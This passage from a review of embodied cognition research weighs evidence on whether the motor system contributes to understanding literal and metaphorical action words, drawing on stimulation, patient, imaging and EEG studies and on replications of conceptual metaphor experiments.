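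Solana and colleagues argued that the effect was real but small. The probability of four false alarms in a row is 0.05 to the fourth power, or about 6 in a million. If the true effect was small, each experiment had about a 42% chance of detecting it, so a mixture of successes and failures would be unsurprising. Small effects are also common in this research. The paper cites a meta-analysis by Alice Winter and colleagues that found an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations. When Solana and colleagues combined the data from all eight experiments, the effect appeared again, and its direction still depended on the delay. They had not planned this analysis, and they called their conclusions preliminary.

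A small effect doesn't fit the individual results very well, because two of the early effects were huge. In the third experiment, people who tapped with their hands chose the abstract interpretation for 22% of hand sentences and 48% of foot sentences. The eighth experiment repeated the third with the same materials and 140 people, and the figures were 23% and 29%, not a significant difference. Low power can explain why an experiment misses a small effect, but not why an earlier, smaller experiment found such a large one. The combined analysis includes those early results, so it isn't independent confirmation. The calculation about false alarms makes chance an unlikely explanation, but an unnoticed difference between the early and late experiments could have produced the same pattern.

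To explain the change of direction, the researchers suggested that simulations take time to develop, so interfering early might have the opposite effect from interfering late. They had expected the shorter delay to change the result, but had not predicted how. In 2022, Casasanto wrote that there was little evidence that changing motor system activity substantially influenced meaning, and cited an early report of this work as a possible exception. The preregistered experiments make that exception much less convincing.

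### Patients who lose control of their movements

Disease and injury can disturb the motor system far more than a magnetic pulse or a tapping task. Parkinson's disease destroys cells deep in the brain that supply dopamine, a chemical the movement circuits need. The drug levodopa partly makes up for the loss, so researchers can compare the same patients on and off the drug.

In 2008, Véronique Boulenger and colleagues tested patients with and without the drug, using a lexical decision task. Just before a word, they sometimes flashed the same word too briefly for the patients to notice, which usually speeds up the response. Without the drug, the flash helped the patients recognise the names of objects but hardly helped with action verbs. With the drug, the flash helped with both.

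This suggests that the brain's movement circuits affect how easily people process action verbs. But dopamine also affects attention and planning, which might matter more for verbs than for nouns. The patients could still recognise the verbs without the drug, so the study did not show that they had lost the meanings.

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) damages the motor cortex more directly, because it kills neurons that carry movement commands, including some in that cortex. Murray Grossman and colleagues reported in 2008 that people with ALS had more trouble with words for actions than with words for objects. Their performance on action words was also related to how much tissue they had lost in motor areas. Weak embodiment and pluralism predict this pattern. However, ALS often damages other parts of the frontal lobes too, and patients who have lost more motor cortex may also have lost more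 tissue elsewhere.

A stroke can damage one ability and spare another. In 2010, Liuba Papeo and colleagues tested how well patients with damage to the left hemisphere could perform actions and understand action verbs. Some patients had trouble performing actions but understood the verbs, and others had the opposite problem. If people needed the ability to perform an action in order to understand the word for it, the first group should have had trouble with the verbs too.

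In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and colleagues reported a case that is especially hard for strong embodiment to explain. The patient, J.R., had corticobasal degeneration, a disease that gradually damages the cortex and deeper structures involved in movement. In repeated tests as the disease progressed, J.R. became steadily worse at performing actions but continued to do well on tests of knowledge about actions. A single test might have shown intact comprehension only because the disease had not yet affected it. Repeated testing makes that explanation less likely, because J.R.'s movement declined for a long time without a matching loss of meaning.

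Neither J.R. nor the stroke patients meet the standard that Gallese and Lakoff set in 2005, which requires a patient to have lost the ability to recognise and imagine the action as well as perform it. But a patient who had lost all three abilities would probably have extensive brain damage, so any problem with the word "grasp" could have many causes. The standard rules out most of the patients researchers can find as evidence against the theory.

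Parkinson's disease and ALS seem to make action words harder to process, which suggests that the motor system or areas close to it may contribute to processing them. Patients like J.R. show that people who have lost much of their ability to act can still understand action words well. Both findings are compatible with weak embodiment, but the second is hard to reconcile with strong embodiment.

### People born without hands

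Patients like J.R. used their hands for decades before they became ill, so they could have formed their concepts through movement and stored them elsewhere, as the developmental view of embodiment allows. People born without hands have never picked up a cup with their fingers, so their hand areas have no such experience to re-run.

Vannuscorps and colleagues found that D.C., who was born without arms or hands, did as well as people with hands on tests of knowledge about tools and other objects normally used by hand. In 2016, Vannuscorps and Caramazza reported that five people born without hands could recognise, anticipate and remember hand actions as well as other people. The five watched actions rather than reading about them, so the result bears more directly on the dispute over mirror neurons than on word meaning. But if people can recognise a grasp without ever having made one, it's hard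 to see why they would need the hand area to understand the word.

A simulation theorist can reply that many people born without hands use their feet to hold cups, write and eat. They might understand "grasp" by simulating a grip with the toes. This fits Gallese and Lakoff's idea that the most general motor neurons represent the goal of grasping, whatever body part achieves it. People born without hands might also simulate the sight of someone else's hand.

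Casasanto's research on body specificity points to another reply. If people simulate their own experience, those with different bodies should form different concepts, so a person born without hands would have a different concept of grasping rather than none. He notes that handedness is the only bodily difference researchers have studied extensively.

These replies are reasonable, but accepting them means giving up the claim that understanding "grasp" depends on the hand area. They can also be tested. If D.C. understands "grasp" through the feet, interfering with the foot area should affect D.C.'s response to the word more than other people's. Without such evidence, the simpler explanation is that people can learn what grasping is from watching others and from language, just as blind people learn what animals look like without seeing them.

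### Redundancy and distributed circuits

Simulation theorists generally answer these null results by saying that no single area holds the meaning of an action word. Gallese and Lakoff argue that the concept of grasping is spread over several lobes, and in Pulvermüller's computer models, most of a word's circuit lies outside motor cortex. If one part of such a circuit stops working, the rest may be enough to understand the word, much as a reader can recognise a printed word with a letter missing. Patients have also had time for their brains to reorganise, so they may understand "grasp" differently from before.

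Redundancy is common in the brain, so we shouldn't expect damage to one area to cause a complete loss of meaning. This protects strong embodiment but also weakens it, because if people can understand "grasp" normally without the hand area, then activity there isn't necessary. A supporter can say that the wider network is necessary, but that network includes parietal and temporal areas where opponents of simulation also expect to find concepts.

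Redundancy also makes the positive results harder to explain. If the circuit can survive years of degeneration, a brief magnetic pulse should hardly affect it. A supporter might answer that a pulse leaves the brain no time to adjust, so people still understand the word but take slightly longer. This would fit small changes in speed, but then the theory should predict when people will be slower and when faster.

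When researchers used TMS to disrupt the region towards the back of the temporal lobe that responds strongly to verbs, motor cortex no longer responded differently to action verbs and other verbs. This suggests that the temporal region passes information about a verb's meaning to motor cortex. Motor cortex could still add detail afterwards, but it doesn't seem to distinguish action words without that input.

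Some simulation theorists think researchers have often tested the wrong motor area. Gijssels and colleagues argued that primary motor cortex carries out movements and supports deliberate imagery, while premotor cortex supports the unconscious simulations involved in reading. A TMS experiment by Barbara Tomasino and colleagues partly fits this view. Pulses over primary motor cortex affected how people processed action verbs when they deliberately imagined the actions, but not when they read the verbs silently or judged how common the verbs were. On this view, the null result of 2024 is expected. But the positive evidence for premotor cortex is still limited, and the experiments by Willems and by Gijssels both relied on lexical decision, a weak test of understanding.

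In *Does the Motor System Play a Causal Role In Action Language Comprehension?*, Solana, Binney and colleagues (2026) announced a larger test of primary motor cortex, to be run in several laboratories after reviewers assess the plan. Volunteers will sort verbs by meaning after TMS that suppresses the hand area, and the researchers will compare hand verbs with other action verbs and abstract ones. If the TMS selectively affects hand verbs, the simplest amodal account will be hard to defend, though Machery could still say that people offload this task onto the motor system. If the TMS has no effect, Pulvermüller's theory will face a more serious problem than Gijssels's, because Pulvermüller's gives primary motor cortex a larger role in the meaning of action words.

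## Whether people think in metaphors when none is spoken

English speakers describe happy people as up, meetings as long and friendly strangers as warm. According to conceptual metaphor theory, they also think about mood, time and affection in terms of height, length and temperature. The theory could be true even if the motor system contributes nothing to the meaning of "grasp".

Casasanto (2010), in *Space for thinking*, calls metaphorical phrases "linguistic metaphors" and the links between concepts in thought "mental metaphors". He uses linguistic metaphors only as a source of hypotheses about mental ones, which avoids McGlone's charge of circularity. The evidence for mental metaphors then has to come from tasks in which participants neither hear nor say the metaphor.

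### Good words at the top of the screen

Meier and Robinson (2004), in *Why the Sunny Side Is Up*, asked 34 students to judge whether words such as "hero" and "liar" were positive or negative. Each word appeared at random near the top or bottom of a screen. The students judged positive words faster at the top and negative words faster at the bottom. In a second experiment, students judged a word in the middle of the screen and then identified a letter above or below it. They identified the upper letters faster after positive words and the lower ones faster after negative words.

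A third experiment reversed the order, so that students first said whether a mark was up or down and then judged a word in the middle. The mark's position gave no advantage to positive or negative words. Meier and Robinson had expected this, because on Lakoff and Johnson's theory people need height to think about goodness but don't need goodness to think about height. But a single null result from 53 people is weak evidence for a one-way link.

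Later results are mixed. A 2025 meta-analysis by Pohl and Miklashevsky combined 111 experiments on value and vertical position. It found an average correlation of 0.44, which is fairly strong for this field, and little sign of publication bias. But the results varied widely for reasons the meta-analysis could not identify, and the correlations were stronger when people had to judge whether something was good or bad. Two experiments in a doctoral thesis failed to reproduce Meier and Robinson's original effect.

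The link may also be less automatic than it first seemed. *Re-Examining the Automaticity and Directionality of the Activation* (Huang and Tse, 2015) found the effect only for positive words, and it disappeared when people had to keep a six-digit number in mind. In *The “good is up” metaphoric effects on recognition* (Jin et al., 2024), the metaphor influenced people's guesses about where a word had appeared but did not help them remember the word. *When the sunny side is down* (Pacini and Barnard) used phrases that run against the usual metaphor, such as "She blew her top", which is negative but points upwards. These phrases reversed Meier and Robinson's pattern, so people do not simply attach "up" to everything good.

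### Long lines and long times

The evidence about time is stronger because the tasks need no words. Casasanto and Boroditsky (2008), in *Time in the mind*, showed volunteers lines that grew across a screen and then vanished. The volunteers clicked a mouse to reproduce either a line's length or its duration. When two lines had the same duration, they judged that the longer line had taken more time. A line's duration had little effect on their judgements of its length.

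In an early version of the experiment, from 2003, the volunteers knew before each line whether they would have to reproduce its length or its duration, so they could have ignored the other property. Even so, a line's length accounted for 82% of the variation in average estimates of duration, while duration accounted for 1% of the variation in average estimates of length. Averaging removes most of the noise in single judgements, so these figures show how consistent the effect was, not how large it was.

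Murphy's alternative is that space and time are separate concepts that happen to have similar structures. This doesn't explain the asymmetry, in which length distorts judgements of time more than time distorts judgements of length. In the 2003 experiment, people's average estimates of both were highly accurate, which counts against the objection that length is simply easier to judge.

If people think about time in terms of space, speakers of languages with different metaphors might do it differently. Greek speakers often call a night "big" where English speakers would call it "long". In *The long and small of it* (Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues, 2026), English speakers compared the durations of tones and dots, and used length words in 85% of their answers and words for size or amount in about 1%. Other volunteers estimated how long a growing line or a container filling with water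 had stayed on the screen. The line's length had more influence on English speakers' estimates, and the amount of water had more influence on Greek speakers' estimates.

The effects of length and amount remained when people did a verbal task at the same time, so silent naming did not explain the difference. After practising Greek-style metaphors, English speakers estimated durations more as Greek speakers did.

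These results support the claim that people use space to think about time, but they complicate Lakoff's account of how the mapping arises. He traced the simplest metaphors to experiences that children everywhere share, mostly before they can talk. If practising new phrases can change a mapping, language must help shape it too. Casasanto and colleagues suggest that people associate duration with both length and amount, and that each use of a phrase such as "a long time" strengthens the association with length and weakens the one with amount.

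### Left-handers, right-handers and the good side

Researchers can use handedness to separate the influence of the body from that of language. English phrases such as "my right-hand man" associate the right with good things, and left-handers hear them as often as anyone else. But left-handers use their left hand more easily. In 2009, Casasanto proposed that people associate good things with the side on which they act more fluently.

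He tested this with a cartoon character, Bob, who had a box on each side of him. Bob was going to the zoo, and he loved zebras but hated pandas, or the other way round. Volunteers chose one box for good things and put the animal Bob loved in it, then put the other animal in the box for bad things. Right-handers tended to put the good animal on the right, and left-handers on the left.

Sasaki, Yonemitsu and Yamada (2019), in *Goodness of the side of the dominant hand*, could not reproduce the result for right-handers. A much larger replication, *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go* (Yamada, Xue and colleagues, 2024), tested 2,222 people in 12 countries and found the effect in both right-handers and left-handers. In each group, 60% put the good animal on the side of their dominant hand, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the effect is real but modest.

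Dapica, Santiago and Solana (2025), in *Does Body-Specificity Stand on Solid Ground?*, applied a z-curve analysis to 117 studies of how people link good and bad with left and right. They estimated that 71% to 76% of the significant results would replicate if the studies were repeated exactly, a much higher rate than for the brain-stimulation studies of action language. The estimate was 81% to 90% for the studies that best test body-specificity, which compare right-handers with left-handers or with people who had lost the fluent use of their right hand. It was lower for studies of reaction time.

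Some of the best tests deliberately changed how easily people could use one hand. In 2011, Casasanto and Evangelia Chrysikou had right-handers handle small objects while wearing a bulky glove on one hand. Those who wore it on the right hand, which made that hand clumsy, then tended to put the good animal on the left. Later experiments found a similar change in people who only watched or imagined one hand being clumsier than the other.

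Handedness is therefore good evidence that a person's body can influence an abstract association without help from language. It is weaker evidence of what goodness means to people. The Bob task makes them choose a side, and someone who prefers the right when forced to choose might never think about left or right when deciding whether a friend has behaved well.

### The warm cup and other failures

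The best-known experiment on warmth has failed to replicate. In 2008, Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported that people who briefly held a cup of hot coffee judged a stranger to have a warmer personality than people who held iced coffee did. In a second experiment, people who handled a hot therapeutic pad were more likely than those who handled a cold one to choose a reward for a friend instead of for themselves. The two experiments had only 41 and 53 volunteers.

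In 2014, Dermot Lynott and colleagues repeated the second experiment in three laboratories, with 861 people, and did not find the effect in any of them. In 2019, Christopher Chabris and colleagues reported that they had repeated both experiments, with 128 and 177 people. The researchers who dealt with the volunteers did not know who had received the hot objects, so they could not influence the answers. Both effects were close to zero.

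Lakoff's main example of a metaphor that children learn from being held is the link between warmth and affection. The failed replications remove the most famous evidence that the link still affects adults' judgements, but they don't show that he was wrong about childhood.

Other effects have failed in large tests too. Steffen Giessner and Thomas Schubert reported in 2007 that people judged a manager more powerful when a longer vertical line separated the manager from the staff on an organisation chart. A large replication in 2018 found no such effect. A later preregistered study also found no effect of line length. However, people in that study put a more powerful leader's box higher on the chart, and changing who was above whom affected their judgements of power. They may have been relying on their knowledge of how such charts work, so this is weak evidence that people think of power as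 height.

Researchers had also claimed that seeing a small number draws attention to the left and a large one to the right, as if people were looking along a mental number line. When 17 laboratories tested 1,105 people, the effect went in the predicted direction only half the time.

### Why a faster response does not show simulation

Even the effects that replicate may not involve simulation. In 2015, Casasanto and Gijssels argued that dozens of papers had wrongly presented evidence for mental metaphors as evidence that people simulate the source domain in the brain areas for perception and action. They did accept that people think metaphorically.

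Casasanto and Gijssels pointed out that psychologists had studied conflicts between a word's meaning and its position, or between a word and the direction of a response, since at least the 1970s, and had explained them without mentioning simulation. If "hero" activates the idea "up" and the word appears at the top of the screen, the two pieces of information agree and the reader responds sooner, whatever format the idea "up" is in. They concluded that these effects would be easy to predict even if the theory of simulation were entirely false.

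Knowledge of space can be called disembodied even though we learn about space by seeing and moving, because the brain has to combine spatial information from several senses. For example, people can tell which object would look bigger after hearing a spoon strike a drinks can and then an oil drum. So at least some knowledge of size must be available to both hearing and sight, and a metaphor could draw on it without re-activating either sense. Similarly, an adult who learned as a child to link pride with height, by standing tall when proud, need not simulate standing up when reading the word "pride".

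An experiment on time supports the distinction. Boroditsky and Ramscar (2002), in *The Roles of Body and Mind in Abstract Thought*, asked people what day a Wednesday meeting falls on after it is moved "forward" two days. People may say Friday if they imagine themselves moving through time, or Monday if they imagine time moving towards them. Their answers changed when they took a flight or waited in a lunch queue. Boroditsky and Ramscar concluded that the way people thought about their journey caused the change, and that the physical experience of moving was not enough by itself.

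An older type of explanation also needs no metaphor. Robert Proctor and Yang Seok Cho proposed in 2006 that people treat one end of many scales, such as "up" or "good", as the default and respond faster when two defaults coincide. This could explain Meier and Robinson's first experiment without any link in meaning between height and goodness. It explains the experiments on time less well, because it doesn't predict that English speakers will attend more to length and Greek speakers to amount.

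### Looking for height in the brain

Researchers have to look at the brain to find out whether people simulate the source domain. Casasanto and Gijssels knew of only one imaging study that had done this for height and goodness, *Puddles, Parties, and Professors* (Quadflieg, Etzel and colleagues, 2011). In the scanner, 21 students saw a shape above or below a horizontal line and silently answered "up" or "down". They also judged whether things such as an attic or a carpet are usually above or below eye level, whether words such as "party" and "disaster" are positive or negative, and whether people such as a boss or a servant are powerful.

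Quadflieg and colleagues trained a program to tell shapes in a high position from shapes in a low position by people's patterns of brain activity. They then gave it the patterns for good and bad words. If "party" makes people think of "up", its pattern should resemble the one for a high shape, and the program should sort good words from bad ones without further training.

| What the program sorted | Where it succeeded | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
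|---|---|---|
| High and low shapes | Visual cortex on both sides; left angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe | 64% to 71% |
| Good and bad words | Left intraparietal sulcus | 67% |
| Good and bad words | Right supramarginal gyrus, in the parietal lobe | 62% |
| Powerful and powerless people | Nowhere | Not reliably above chance |

For words such as "attic", the program reached only 60% accuracy in the parietal lobe, which was not quite significant. It did better in people who said they tended to think in pictures. Its accuracy for good and bad words had no such relationship with thinking in pictures, so readers may picture an attic but do something else when they read "party".

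The program could sort good and bad words only from activity in parietal areas that combine several kinds of information, not from activity in visual cortex. Casasanto and Gijssels took this as evidence that the brain represents the height in "good is up" outside the areas specialised for one sense.

The study is too weak to support much of that conclusion. The two areas whose activity distinguished good words from bad were not among those that Quadflieg and colleagues reported as reliably distinguishing high shapes from low ones. They tested 12 areas, some of them overlapping, with three kinds of word, so one or two successes could occur by chance, although the result for the left intraparietal sulcus is less likely to be a fluke (p = 0.006). The program also failed when they trained it on the words and tested it on the shapes. The failure in visual cortex is hard to interpret, because a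 reader who simulated looking up might not produce the same pattern as someone looking at a small circle above a line. The study does show that the brain evidence for simulating height was missing when many researchers were already claiming it in their papers.

### The case for embodied metaphor

Defenders of embodied metaphor can point to experiments in which people move before they read. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs has argued that people understand a phrase such as "grasp a concept" by imagining the action, even though nobody can physically grasp a concept. Jamrozik and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Gibbs and Nicole Wilson in 2007, in which people decided faster that "grasp a concept" made sense if they had just made a grasping movement or imagined making one.

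This is better evidence than a faster response to a word at the top of a screen, because a specific body movement affected how people dealt with a metaphor. But the objection still applies, because making or imagining a grasp also brings the concept of grasping to mind, whatever its format, and that could help people recognise the word "grasp" in the next sentence. It would be useful to test the phrase "understand a concept" as a comparison. If people think of understanding as grasping, the movement should help with that phrase too, though perhaps less. If it helps only when the word "grasp" appears, the word itself is the likelier explanation. Even a positive result for "understand" would support the mental metaphor more than the simulation, since an amodal concept of grasping could provide the link.

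Defenders can also reject the standard of proof. Image schemas such as containment and height are more general than any particular sight or movement, so there is little reason to expect them in the brain areas that handle sensory and motor details. Lakoff and Gallese already placed such general concepts in secondary areas. Casasanto and Gijssels allow that source domains might come from bodily experience and be stored in convergence zones without re-activation of the senses. Dapica and colleagues treat the handedness results as support for embodiment in the sense that bodily experience shapes how people think.

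On this broader definition, the evidence for embodied metaphor is much better, particularly the evidence from handedness. But it supports only the developmental claim, which an amodal theorist can also accept. Defenders have a better chance of showing simulation with "grasping an idea" than with "good is up", because grasping is a specific action with a known place on the motor map.

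## Whether metaphorical action sentences engage the motor system

In 2005, Gallese and Lakoff predicted that "He grasped the idea" would activate the brain areas people use for grasping. Researchers have since tested this with brain scans, electrode recordings, magnetic stimulation and studies of patients. The most consistent positive results come from a part of the parietal lobe that plans hand actions. Few positive results come from the hand areas of primary motor or premotor cortex, so whether the prediction holds depends partly on which areas count as motor.

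### What to compare the metaphor with

A scan of someone reading "The public grasped the idea" shows activity in many parts of the brain, most of it related to seeing the words, sounding them out and working out the grammar. To isolate the effect of the metaphor, researchers subtract the activity for some other material. Desai argues in his 2021 review that rows of hash marks are a poor choice because people silently pronounce sentences but not hash marks, and silent speech uses motor and premotor cortex. Literal sentences don't work either, because if people simulate grasping for both "grasped the idea" and "grasped the handle", the subtraction removes that activity.

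An abstract paraphrase such as "The public understood the idea" is a better control for a metaphor, but the two sentences have to be equally difficult, since a harder sentence demands more attention and raises activity in many brain areas. Another good method is to compare metaphors whose verbs involve different body parts. Hand metaphors should activate the hand area more than leg metaphors do, and the reverse should hold for the leg area. Both kinds are figurative and contain action verbs, so neither feature could explain the difference.

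Close paraphrases are hard to find in large numbers. Experimenters who use only close ones have to repeat the few sentences they have, and the brain responds less to a sentence it has just processed. Those who want many different sentences have to accept looser matches.

The paraphrase comparison also tests only part of conceptual metaphor theory. It shows whether the word "grasp" engages the motor system when the topic is understanding. On the strong version of the theory, people's whole concept of understanding depends on grasping and similar actions, so "understood the idea" might activate the hand area too. Subtracting that activation would then remove the predicted effect. Testing the strong version would require comparing "understood the idea" with an equally abstract sentence that no metaphor connects with the hands.

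Word order is another problem. In "He kicked the habit", the reader sees "kicked" before "the habit", and may briefly think of a real kick. Schuil, Smits and Zwaan (2013), in *Sentential Context Modulates the Involvement of the Motor Cortex in Action Language*, avoided this by using Dutch subordinate clauses, in which the verb comes last. One of their sentences reads, word for word, "Everyone was happy when grandma another topic cut", where "cut" means "broached". Because "another topic" comes first, the reader already knows that "cut" is not literal when it appears.

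Schuil and colleagues found that the hand areas of primary motor and premotor cortex responded more to verbs in literal sentences than in figurative ones. But these areas responded no more to hand verbs than to foot verbs, even in literal sentences, so the activity may not reflect simulated hand movements. The study also had no abstract paraphrases for comparison, so it shows that figurative verbs engage these areas less than literal verbs do, but not whether they engage them at all.

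### Seven imaging experiments

The debate centres on seven experiments published between 2006 and 2013. Lisa Aziz-Zadeh, Ana Raposo and Leonor Romero Lauro led one each, and Véronique Boulenger led two. Desai and colleagues reported the other two in *The Neural Career of Sensory-motor Metaphors* (2011) and *A piece of the action* (2013). Boulenger's 2012 experiment used MEG, and the rest used fMRI. Participant and sentence counts come from Desai's review.

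| Experiment | Participants | Sentences of each kind | Figurative sentences | Result for the figurative sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz-Zadeh, 2006 | 12 | 5, each shown 8 times | Mouth, hand and foot metaphors | No effect in the areas that responded to watching the actions |
| Raposo, 2009 | 22 | 28 | Arm and leg idioms | Motor activity did not match the body part |
| Boulenger, 2009 | 18 | 38 | Arm and leg idioms | Motor activity matched the body part, in a late period |
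| Desai and colleagues, 2011 | 22 | 81 | Hand and arm metaphors | Parietal planning area active; primary motor cortex more active for less familiar metaphors |
| Boulenger, 2012 | 18 | 38 | Arm and leg idioms | Arm area favoured arm sentences, with idioms and literal sentences combined |
| Desai and colleagues, 2013 | 27 | 40 | Hand and arm metaphors and idioms | Parietal planning area active for metaphors, no motor area active for idioms |
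| Romero Lauro, 2013 | 24 | 21 | Arm and leg metaphors and idioms | An area for hand sentences active for arm metaphors |

The three experiments that compared metaphors with abstract sentences all found some activity in areas related to action. Romero Lauro's result is closest to Gallese and Lakoff's prediction because the activity was in the precentral gyrus, the ridge that contains the body map. The experiments that tested whether brain activity matched the body part used in the action mostly used idioms, and their results conflict.

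### Aziz-Zadeh's negative result

Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues showed volunteers videos of mouth, hand and foot actions to locate the premotor areas that respond to each. The volunteers also read literal phrases about such actions and figurative ones such as "biting off more than you can chew". The literal phrases activated the area for the matching body part, but the figurative phrases did not.

Desai attributes the lack of an effect for metaphors to the small sample and the repetition. Aziz-Zadeh tested 12 people, while specialists often recommend 20 to 30. There were only five sentences of each kind, so every volunteer read each one eight times, which would have weakened the response. But the literal phrases still produced an effect in the same 12 people after the same repetition. Desai's explanation works only if metaphors engage premotor cortex less than literal phrases do. Weak embodiment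 allows for this, but it doesn't fit the idea that "grasping a concept" engages the circuits for grasping as much as "grasping a cup" does.

According to *Motor activation in literal and non-literal sentences*, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues suggested that people might use motor representations when they first meet a phrase such as "grasping the situation" and stop once they know it well.

### The parietal planning area

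The 2011 experiment by Desai and colleagues had the most sentences of the seven and the closest paraphrases. They wrote 81 sets of three sentences, such as "The daughter grasped the flowers", "The jury grasped the concept" and "The jury understood the concept". The subject of each metaphor was a group or thing unlikely to perform a physical action. It appeared on the screen half a second before the rest of the sentence, so readers could expect a figurative verb. Readers judged silently whether each sentence made sense, which avoided motor activity from pressing a button.

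A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the results. In a separate test, 24 people took an average of 1,277 milliseconds to judge the metaphors and 1,265 to judge the paraphrases.

Literal sentences and metaphors both activated the left anterior inferior parietal lobule more than the paraphrases did, and to a similar extent. This area is behind the brain's touch cortex. People with damage there have trouble imitating gestures and miming the use of tools, and magnetic pulses to part of it delay the planning of goal-directed actions. The activity also overlapped with activity recorded when the volunteers made a fist, turned a palm up and touched thumb to little finger. This overlap doesn't show that the shared activity was specific to motor control, because the researchers compared the movements with rest, and moving on instruction also involves touch, attention and remembering a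 sequence.

On average, primary motor cortex was no more active for either the metaphors or the literal sentences than for the paraphrases. Since the experiment didn't detect a response there even to "grasped the flowers", its failure to detect one to "grasped the concept" is only weak evidence that metaphors don't engage this area.

Like the paraphrases, the metaphors also activated part of the left temporal lobe more than the literal sentences did. Desai and colleagues concluded that understanding an action metaphor combines a simulation with an abstract component. This fits Murphy's weak version of metaphor theory, in which the concept of understanding has its own structure and the metaphor only adds to it.

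### Familiar and unfamiliar metaphors

Another 28 people rated how familiar each sentence was. The less familiar a metaphor was, the more active primary motor cortex was when the volunteers in the scanner read it. Familiarity had less effect on the response to the paraphrases, so the extra effort of reading any unusual sentence doesn't fully explain the result. Desai and colleagues proposed that people understand a new metaphor through a detailed simulation, and that this simulation becomes less detailed with use until it involves only planning areas. They contrasted this gradual change with the career of metaphor theory, in which people switch from comparing two things to placing one in a category.

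If they are right, "He grasped the idea" is an unhelpful example for the 2005 prediction, because the metaphor is so familiar that primary motor cortex should hardly respond to it.

The familiarity effect could also come from deliberate imagery, which Gijssels and colleagues linked to primary motor cortex. Readers are more likely to picture something when a phrase is odd than when it is common. Picturing the action may well help them work out what the phrase means, but Machery could call that offloading. The metaphors may also have differed in other ways, such as how vivid their verbs were. A better test would be to teach people a new metaphor and scan them before and after weeks of practice, so that the words stayed the same and only their familiarity changed.

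### Whether the verb alone explains the activity

Readers might also activate the hand meaning of "grasp" out of habit, although it contributes nothing to understanding "grasped the concept". Desai and colleagues replied that when a word has two meanings, readers drop the irrelevant one within about 300 milliseconds. A meaning dropped that quickly should produce a weaker fMRI response than one that readers need for the whole sentence, yet the parietal response to metaphors was about as strong as the response to literal sentences. Brief activation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but readers could keep the hand meaning in mind for longer without using it.

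The 2013 experiment tested the role of habit more directly by adding idioms. It included the metaphor "The congress is grasping the state of the affairs" and the idiom "The congress is grasping at straws in the crisis". The metaphors activated the parietal planning area, but the idioms activated no motor area, although both contained the same verbs. Desai and colleagues concluded that an action verb alone is not enough to engage the motor system.

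Their data don't fully support this. The parietal response to idioms was between the responses to metaphors and to abstract sentences and did not differ reliably from either, so the experiment doesn't show that idioms engage the area less than metaphors do. The abstract sentences weren't paraphrases this time, either. The one that went with the two sentences about Congress was "The congress is causing a big trade deficit again".

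Desai and colleagues also reported that activity rose steadily from abstract sentences to idioms to metaphors to literal sentences. But their analysis kept only the places where activity rose at every step, so the trend looks smooth partly because of their method. *The role of embodied cognition in action language comprehension* likewise describes motor activation as a continuum that depends partly on how concrete a sentence is.

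### The timing of metaphors in EEG

Concrete words such as "chair" produce a larger negative signal at the front of the head than abstract words such as "truth". Researchers often take this concreteness effect as a sign that people retrieve sensory and motor details. In 2019, Vicky Lai and colleagues looked for it in metaphors from Desai's 2011 experiment. The literal sentence "The man bent the rod" produced the effect between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the verb appeared, and the metaphorical "The church bent the rules" produced it between 200 and 500. If readers had dropped the physical meaning of "bent" as soon as they recognised the metaphor, the effect should have faded by about 300 milliseconds.

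Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The concrete processing of Chinese action metaphors*, found much the same in 23 Chinese speakers, who read metaphors such as "The company broke the rules" and paraphrases such as "The company violated the rules". Between 200 and 500 milliseconds, both the metaphors and literal sentences such as "The doctor broke the cup" produced a larger frontal signal than the paraphrases. From 300 milliseconds, the metaphors also produced a larger signal at the back of the head than the literal sentences did, probably because fitting the verb to its context took more effort.

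Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that this does not directly show activity in sensorimotor cortex. They also pointed out that most of their action verbs contained a written component meaning "hand", which might have made readers think of hands before they understood the verb.

On Desai's account, new metaphors should need the most detailed simulation, but a 2020 EEG experiment in French found evidence against this. Thirty-six people read new two-word metaphors such as "fat sentence" and literal phrases such as "fat hip". The literal phrases produced a concreteness effect, but the metaphors did not. Among the less concrete metaphors, the more abstract ones produced a larger frontal signal, the reverse of the usual pattern.

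These metaphors described no actions, so the experiment has little bearing on the hand area. The volunteers also answered only about two-thirds of the comprehension questions correctly, where guessing would have gotten half right, so they may not have understood some of the phrases. But the result makes the other two EEG experiments harder to interpret. If abstractness can also enlarge the frontal signal, a large signal for "broke the rules" doesn't necessarily mean readers are retrieving the physical details of breaking something.

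### Stimulation and Parkinson's disease

In 2011, Cristina Cacciari and colleagues had eight people read Italian sentences containing verbs such as "run", then sent magnetic pulses to the leg area of their motor cortex and measured the twitch in a leg muscle. The twitch was largest after literal sentences ("The man runs in the beautiful country"). It was smaller after sentences in which a road "runs" along a river, and smaller still after metaphors ("The woman runs with her fantasy often"). Idioms such as "Between the neighbors runs bad blood" had no effect.

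The order fits weak embodiment well, but a muscle twitch doesn't measure comprehension, and eight people is a very small sample. The researchers then used almost the same sentences in *Motor activation in literal and non-literal sentences*, where people judged whether each sentence made sense by pressing a button with a finger or a foot. They were faster with the foot only for the literal sentences. The researchers suggested that the verb activates the motor system early, and that the activity fades sooner when the sentence is less about movement.

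Two experiments tested whether stimulating the hand area changes how people process metaphors. Reilly and colleagues sent pulses to this area 150, 300 or 450 milliseconds after the verb. At 300 milliseconds, the pulses slowed judgements of literal and metaphorical action sentences, compared with pulses to the back of the brain. The pulses did not have the same effect on abstract sentences. The result for metaphors narrowly missed significance in one of the two analyses (p = 0.053). In 2021, Karim Johari and colleagues used a weak current to excite the hand area of 23 people. It sped up judgements of literal, metaphorical and idiomatic action sentences, relative to sentences with visual verbs.

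These results are the best signs that motor cortex contributes something to processing action metaphors. The directions of the effects make sense if the pulses interrupted the hand area and the current excited it. In Pulvermüller's 2005 experiment, however, pulses over the hand area made people faster with hand words. Both newer studies also had sample sizes that were about average for the stimulation studies that Solana and Santiago found to have low power.

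In 2013, Leonardo Fernandino and colleagues compared patients with Parkinson's disease with healthy people of similar age. The disease slowed the patients' judgements of literal action sentences and idioms more than their judgements of abstract sentences, but it did not reliably do so for metaphors. Desai suspects that the patients kept up their speed on metaphors by making more mistakes, and their accuracy showed a weak trend in that direction (p < 0.08). But that doesn't explain the effect on idioms. If people rely less on the motor system as a phrase becomes more fixed, idioms should have been the least affected of the action sentences.

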